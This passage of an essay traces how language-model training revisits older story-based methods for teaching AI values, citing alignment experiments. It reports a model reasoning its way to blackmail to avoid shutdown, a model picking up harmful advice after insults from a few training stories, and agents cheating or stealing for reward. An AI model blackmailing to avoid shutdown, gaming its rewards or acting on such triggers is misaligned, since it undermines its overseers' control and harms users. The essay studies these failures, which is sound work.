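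Removing unwanted text only partly solves the problem. The model that Tice and colleagues trained without discussion of AI made fewer harmful choices than the unfiltered model but scored worse on tests of traits such as manipulativeness. They suspect that it had learned so little about how AIs behave that its answers moved closer to chance. Good examples helped far more, and combining them with filtering lowered the misalignment rate on the article questions to 4%.

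Developers still rely on existing text for most of what a model knows about human values, but they now treat that text's portrayals of AI as something to correct.

### From typical stories to chosen ones

Scheherazade kept what many writers mentioned and discarded the rest, and Riedl argued against selecting stories at all. Pretraining still resembles what he had in mind, since common patterns in the text influence the model more than rare ones, but developers no longer assume that the result is good enough.

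Riedl's group had also moved away from this position. Nahian and colleagues argue that text collected from the internet carries the biases of online communities, and that crowdsourced stories have similar problems and often come from people with no expertise. They recommend a small collection from a magazine, designed to teach children how to behave, which means trusting the magazine's editors over the average storyteller.

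Anthropic goes further and has a language model write the stories to specification. This was hardly possible in 2016, when Riedl noted that generating stories with neural networks "has not fared well to date." For one of the collections that Kutasov and colleagues describe, Claude listed types of documents, divided them into subtypes and wrote drafts. A fresh copy of Claude then revised each draft. The instructions called for a variety of tones, including criticism of the constitution, but ruled out any document that showed Claude acting against it.

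Such a collection describes how a company wants an AI to behave, whether or not AIs in stories usually behave that way. Moreno's objection that choosing the stories is a political act applies more strongly here than it did to Quixote, because a single company wrote the constitution, whereas sixty strangers wrote the robbery stories.

An experiment in *Story Imprinting* shows why averaging offers less protection than Riedl hoped. A language model learned to give harmful advice after an insult, although fewer than 2% of its training stories showed this. In a corpus of 60 stories, the same proportion would be a single story, which Scheherazade would have discarded as noise. The language model learned the pattern because the other stories contained no insults, so it had no example of a helper who stays helpful after one.

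The model had learned what was typical of a situation, however rare that situation was in the whole collection. Antiheroes may be a small minority of all characters, as Riedl said, but still be the majority in some kinds of scenes, possibly including those in which people try to shut down an AI. Language-model training therefore no longer relies for safety on the assumption that typical behavior is acceptable, although pretraining still learns from what is typical.

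### Acting like a character that resembles the assistant

Riedl wanted a machine to act like the protagonist, but Quixote rewarded every event in the plot, whoever performed it. In Story Shaping, the designer chooses the character, and the method works as well for a thief as for an adventurer. Peng and colleagues wrote separate stories for a thief, a thug, a bum and an adventurer, and trained an agent on each. When participants were asked which of two agents had a given character, they were right 58% to 73% of the time and wrong 12% to 24% of the time (the rest couldn't tell).

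A language model trained on stories isn't told which character to copy. The *Story Imprinting* experiments suggest that it mostly copies characters who resemble the one it is playing, usually a helpful assistant. A character's manner seems to matter more than its role. The model strongly favored a polite helper's habit over a dismissive character's, but when both characters were polite and one was asking for help, the gap narrowed to about 30% versus 20%.

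Some of the similarities that matter are hard to foresee. In one experiment, the helpers in the stories differed only in their university, which the text revealed through details such as a sweatshirt or a cup. The model adopted the habit of helpers from places like Yale and Stanford in about 50% of conversations, and the habit of helpers from less prestigious universities in 22%. It also took on the opinions of characters from elite universities. It argued for putting future generations first in 55% of its answers to open questions when those characters did, and in 21% when they argued for helping people alive today.

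No one had trained the model to think of itself as an Ivy League graduate. A developer who writes a story about a kind AI therefore can't be sure that the model will become like the AI rather than, say, the well-spoken scientist who works with it.

"Act like the protagonist" has become something closer to "act like the character you are playing." It is still unclear whether making that character the protagonist helps. The stories in these experiments are short conversations between two people with hardly any plot, and the novels that had little effect on Tice's model differed from the more effective documents in too many ways to settle the question.

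### Where reward remains

Quixote could learn from a story only after the program had turned it into reward points. Training a language model on text also uses a number, which measures how badly the model predicted the next token, but nobody has to decide how many points waiting in line is worth. Anthropic's first stories improved a model's behavior in the dilemmas without any reinforcement learning, so a model can learn values from stories without an explicit reward.

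Rewards are used again later in training. Kutasov and colleagues have used the same dilemmas for reinforcement learning, rewarding good behavior, and report similar effects. But a learned reward can misjudge some kinds of behavior. They also tried selecting training examples with Anthropic's preference model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. This worked even worse than keeping only the answers in which the AI behaved well, which had helped only a little. They believe the preference model was poor at recognizing good behavior in such situations.

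The more serious problem is with rewards for other things, such as getting code to pass its tests. Developers can now teach values through stories and documents without turning those values into a reward, but this may not stop a model from cheating when cheating increases its reward. The Pharmacy World agent similarly stole once an honest purchase earned it no extra reward. Kutasov and colleagues list making rewards consistent with the constitution among the remaining work.

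### Matching stories to actions

Matching what it read in stories to what it could do was one of Quixote's weakest points. A chatbot has no such step because it both reads and acts in text. Story Shaping had already reduced the need for matching. One of ChatGPT's stories about buying clothes mentioned a mall directory that the game didn't have, but the agent still tried on the clothes and paid for them.

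The difficulty returns when a model uses tools, as it did for Claude 4 after safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues found that a small change to this training helped: they added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions, but kept the users' harmful requests the same. The tools were not useful for any of the requests, yet the model improved faster on the dilemmas than it did with the plain conversations.

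This suggests that a model can learn what to say in a situation without learning what to do there. The connection between words and actions now forms inside the network during training instead of through explicit matching. This removes a lot of manual work, but the connection is uncertain and mistakes are harder to find. Harrison and Riedl could look through a list of matches and see that "buy" had been paired with "pick up," while Kutasov and colleagues had to infer from the model's behavior what was missing.

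### Reasons that now do some work

Riedl praised stories for showing what characters think, but his early systems made almost no use of those thoughts. Language models have supported this assumption more than the other six, because they can learn from the explanation of an act as well as the act itself.

The best evidence comes from chats, where examples with ethical reasoning helped Claude far more than plain refusals did. Kutasov and colleagues print samples of models' reasoning in the blackmail scenario. In one, the model called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and chose it because a shutdown would keep it from pursuing its goal. A model trained on ethical advice considered blackmail among five options, but rejected it as a violation of the executive's privacy and accepted the shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it. These are single examples, and a model's stated reasons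 may not be what drives its behavior. But Arnold and colleagues had complained that a machine trained on behavior alone couldn't explain why people wait in line, and the model trained on ethical advice could at least give that kind of explanation for its choice.

The evidence for stories is less direct. Narrated reasons probably help, but the spreadsheet experiment, which isolated the effect of narration, measured only which tasks a model prefers. No one has yet directly tested the effect on moral behavior.

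Harrison's comic project has moved in the same direction. His 2024 slides include a prompt for GPT-4o to explain why each principle applies. However, the classifier that Nahian and colleagues trained on the results learned only the names of the principles. Its answer matched one of GPT-4o's two choices 75% of the time.

### Lessons that carry over to new situations

Quixote needed new stories and new training for every situation. The comic classifier was an early attempt to avoid this. Its developers tested it, without further training, on events from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for writers, and on summaries of science fiction.

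The best version labeled 74% of the *Plotto* events correctly. Judging from the other reported scores, about three-quarters of the events had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done equally well. The classifier had some ability to tell good events from bad ones, but not much. On the science fiction, the best version scored 73%, compared with about 62% for always giving the more common label. After some training on each source, accuracy rose to 84% on *Plotto* and 87% on the science fiction.

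Language models generalize further from their training stories. The model that learned to give harmful advice after an insult did so in conversations about medicine, cooking and home safety, in scenarios that none of its stories covered. Training on stories about spreadsheets also changed models' preferences about tasks the stories never mentioned. When asked to choose between a logic puzzle and recommending something comforting to watch or read, a model trained on stories whose characters enjoyed spreadsheets picked the puzzle 61% of the time, compared with 32% if the characters disliked spreadsheets and 38% before this training. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution made blackmail less common, even though the constitution doesn't describe the blackmail scenario.

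It is hard to predict when training on stories will improve behavior in situations the stories don't describe. Training on advice given in ordinary chats improved Claude's behavior as an agent, while training on documents about well-behaved AIs made no clear difference to the agents in OpenAI's study. Developers no longer assume that each situation needs its own stories, but they have to test which situations a given set of stories will cover.

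### The seven verdicts

| Assumption | Scheherazade and Quixote | Language-model training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A culture's stories hold its values | Assumed, but tested only on stories written for the purpose | Learns from existing text, then corrects its portrayals of AI | Changed |
| Typical behavior is acceptable | Kept what many writers mentioned | Adds selected and machine-written examples | Dropped as a safeguard |
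| The learner should act like the protagonist | Rewarded every plot event, whoever performed it | Model tends to copy characters that resemble the assistant | Changed |
| Values must become an explicit reward | Turned each matched event into points | Learns from text directly; rewards come later and can conflict with it | Dropped as a requirement |
| Story events correspond to available actions | Matched by hand or by similar wording | No matching step, but good answers may not lead to good actions | Changed |
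| Stories show thoughts and reasons | Praised, but left out of the plot graph | Trains on explanations, with measurable benefits | Kept, and now used |
| Each situation needs its own stories | New stories and training each time | Lessons often carry over, but unpredictably | Dropped |
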